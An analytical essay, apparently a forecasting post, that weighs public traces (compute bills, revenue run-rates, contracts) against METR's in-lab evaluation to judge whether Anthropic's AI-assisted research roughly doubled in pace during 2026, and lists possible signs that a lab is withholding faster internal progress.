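| Best public model's ECI | 161.0 in June, up 31 points in two years | 90% interval of 158.2–169.2 | Fits | Fits if the speed-up was recent | Fits |

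Most of these traces fit all three hypotheses. A lab whose compute was growing fourfold a year would sign similar contracts, fill similar buildings and advertise for similar staff whether or not its research had sped up.

Anthropic's ECI score, which looks like the most direct evidence, rose by 15.5 points a year, the same rate as the whole frontier since April 2024. A slow stretch followed by a fast one would give the same average.

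### Weighing the evidence without double counting

The run-rate is the only trace that separates the hypotheses much. Suppose the outsider starts by giving each hypothesis the same probability, and judges that a fivefold rise in sales in under five months is three times as likely if Anthropic's products were improving faster. Both numbers are judgements. The odds are then

steady : in products : inside = 1 : 3 : 1

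or 20%, 60% and 20%.

The run-rate, the leaked revenue figures and the leaked compute bill all come from Anthropic's own accounts and projections, and the bill rises partly because the company has more customers to serve. Treating them as three independent clues, each favoring the products hypothesis by a factor of three, would give odds of 1 : 27 : 1 and put that hypothesis at 93%. That is far more confidence than the evidence supports, because it counts the same information more than once.

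Industry revenue would have been another false confirmation. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to that point. The total includes Anthropic's sales, so it isn't independent evidence. Combined growth can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. If one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold over three years.

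None of this evidence distinguishes steady progress from faster progress inside the company. The two differ mainly in models that customers can't buy, so the equal 20% shares are still just the outsider's starting assumption.

Anthropic had publicly addressed that difference in its August risk report, which said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This was a lab's description of its own research rather than a commercial trace, and outsiders had some reason to doubt such statements. In May, METR (2026) had found the evidence on automated research in the report's February edition inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubted a different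 claim, that Anthropic's Mythos model was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

Still, a company that admits to some acceleration is probably not making steady progress. An outsider who took the August statement seriously might have lowered the probability of steady progress from 20% to 10%, without learning much about how to divide the remaining probability among the other hypotheses.

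### What METR did inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Brinsa reports that the team did not request or receive access to unreleased models.

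The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An unreleased model has no launch date, so METR could place it on the timeline by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. METR then compared two slopes:

speed-up = AECI points a year since October 2025 ÷ AECI points a year from March 2024 to October 2025

The recent slope was about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one was about 15.

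| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

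The 1.4 figure has two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The scores come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so they don't show that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast at messier work.

METR's overall judgement relied on more than these scores, and outsiders can't see most of the rest. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered and what kind of material it covered, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that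 the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Most of the evaluators, but not all, accepted the estimate of about two.

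### How the outsider's estimate compares

Anthropic's third-quarter bill implies an average of 1.8–2.6 million H100e, which is within the outsider's estimated range. A sales forecast would have been less accurate. Extrapolating the $47 billion run-rate at 2025's tenfold yearly growth would have predicted about $96 billion for September 1, when the true figure was probably near $68 billion.

The outsider's favoured hypothesis, faster progress in products, was mostly right about the pace. According to Mowshowitz, including the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Much of the acceleration was therefore already visible before METR added those models.

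But the public models alone also fit a simpler account: a single big jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. That account is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos could still explain part of the rise, but only if the later slope was also 1.63 times the earlier one. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6–1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same underlying models.

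The outsider could learn much less about the cause from the traces. METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Contracts, buildings and chip counts best reveal growth in compute, so even a perfect reading of them would have missed most of what METR thinks caused the acceleration.

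### Was AI really the cause?

The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help the researchers would need. Cotra is at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation treats capability as a product:

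effective compute = training compute × gains from better algorithms

Suppose each factor used to double once a year, making two doublings in all. Twice the pace means four doublings a year. If training compute still provides only one, algorithms have to provide three, which means progressing three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour speeds up, a two- to threefold gain in algorithms requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their work. The two figures are close, but this is weak support because Cotra's depends on several assumptions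 and the polls collected emoji votes.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they have four times as many ideas to test, so the lab has a strong reason to give them four times as much compute. AI alone would make progress 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), and the extra compute would raise that to 4 times. By this accounting, 55% of the speedup comes from AI and 45% from compute, which splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use compute too.

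The weak point is the assumption that a lab can keep adding compute at the same cost. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, reports that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Anthropic may have faced a similar rise. If its short-notice compute cost $4.50 an hour, as Google's did at SpaceX, it was 2.6 to 4.3 times as expensive as the company's long-term capacity. That would meet the 2.5-fold threshold for one doubling of research compute, but not the roughly sixfold threshold for two.

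A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because it got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. This explanation doesn't require any help from AI researchers. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and the change is visible in scores for public models, though the data are sparse. This delay would also help explain why METR's speed-up shrinks to 1.4 when other labs' models are included.

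The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A late gain from reinforcement learning should produce a faster but steady pace, as it apparently did at OpenAI. If AI is speeding up the research that improves AI, the pace could keep rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to this over the next year. METR saw internal evidence on the cause that its critics haven't, which is a reason to give its view more weight, but the size of the speed-up is better supported than the 80% figure.

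### Anthropic's statement of November 10

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold is reached only if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

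On November 10 Anthropic declared in its amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published a safety document concluding that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety document's conclusion was only about that model. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so the declaration is weak confirmation of METR's estimate.

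METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company had crossed the line by July 15, more than six weeks before the outsider's September 1 estimate. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean against this view.

The private version of the August report was also less reassuring than the public one. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version accurately described this as less than two, but an outsider who read only that version could have imagined a much smaller number.

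### Better algorithms need no new contract

A lab that finds a way to train the same model with half the compute gains as much effective compute as one that doubles its training chips. Doubling the chips takes six months at fourfold growth a year and leaves records at chip makers, landlords and utilities, while the better algorithm may leave no commercial record.

Outsiders can't easily correct for this by adding a standard allowance for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI warns that estimates of that progress rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the progress may also come from better training data rather than better algorithms in the strict sense.

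A large part of the measured gains from new methods may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get bigger. If so, a lab needs a large fleet to benefit fully from them, and outsiders can partly infer from its compute how much it can gain. They still can't tell from its compute when someone discovers a new method.

### Chips can move from serving to research

Anthropic uses custom software to switch compute easily between developing models, speeding up its own work and serving customers, according to an interview with its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Outsiders would not see compute move from one use to another.

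Suppose a lab divides 2 million H100e evenly between research and serving. If it raises the research share to 70%, research compute grows by 40%, equivalent to about three months of growth at the usual pace of fourfold a year. Serving compute falls by 40%, so customers would probably notice. But if the fleet also grows to 3.33 million, serving stays at 1 million and research rises to 2.33 million. Outsiders would see the fleet grow by two-thirds, while research compute had more than doubled.

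Even a known research share leaves open what the research chips are doing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research bills with the estimated cost of training the models they released. They matched each spending period to models released about a quarter later, and calculated the cost of a final training run from

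cost = training operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak speed × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for its Hailuo 02 model, and leaving out the Hailuo family lowers it to about 12%. These figures are shares of spending, and final training runs probably account for a larger share of the computation because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

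If Anthropic's pattern is similar to OpenAI's, outsiders have almost no chance of detecting an extra final training run from Anthropic's total compute. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million altogether. A secret run at that price would have been 9% of Anthropic's second-quarter compute bill, but the outsider's estimate of Anthropic's compute could have been wrong by up to 40%.

### An unreleased model earns no revenue

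Even if a model brings in no revenue, employees can use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they were trying many more.

As research speeds up, holding a model back for the same length of time hides more progress. If models improve by 15 points a year, a lab that withholds one for three months is about 4 points ahead of what the public can test. At 29 points a year, the lead is about 7 points, more than the June gap between OpenAI's best model and Google's.

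A lab's costs help outsiders only a little in detecting whether employees are using an unreleased model. Such use adds to the compute bill, but so do ordinary experiments and serving customers, and suppliers charge the same rate for all three.

### Possible warning signs

The chip-switching example suggests looking for a lab whose compute grows quickly while it limits how much customers can use. The lab could be reserving new chips for research because its internal results are unusually good. The ordinary explanation is that demand is growing even faster than supply. A newer model may also need more chips for each answer.

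Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill is consistent with research taking either a larger or a smaller share of its chips. The bill grew much faster than revenue, which looks like a shift towards research. But if the short-term half of the bill cost $4.50 an hour, and everything in the second quarter was at long-term prices of $1.05–1.70, then the amount of compute grew by only 8–21%, more slowly than sales. The true growth was probably higher, because Anthropic began renting Colossus 1 in May, so the second quarter probably included some expensive compute too.

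| Sign | Why it might matter | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows while customers face limits | The lab is moving chips to research | Demand has outgrown supply |
| A long gap between releases while compute grows | The lab is using its best model only internally | A failed training run, longer safety tests or too few chips to serve a large model |
| The lab pays a premium for compute at short notice while sales are flat | Research has become more valuable to it | A new data centre is late |
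| Employees describe tools that customers can't buy | An unreleased model is already helping research | Routine testing before a launch |

Two or three of these signs together would mean more than one, provided that they came from different sources.

Changes in a company's legal filings may be more informative than any of these signs. On October 26, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. Zinner found that a week later Anthropic had added that this had already happened. Lawyers fill prospectuses with hypothetical risks as a precaution, but a statement that one has already occurred is much harder to dismiss as routine.
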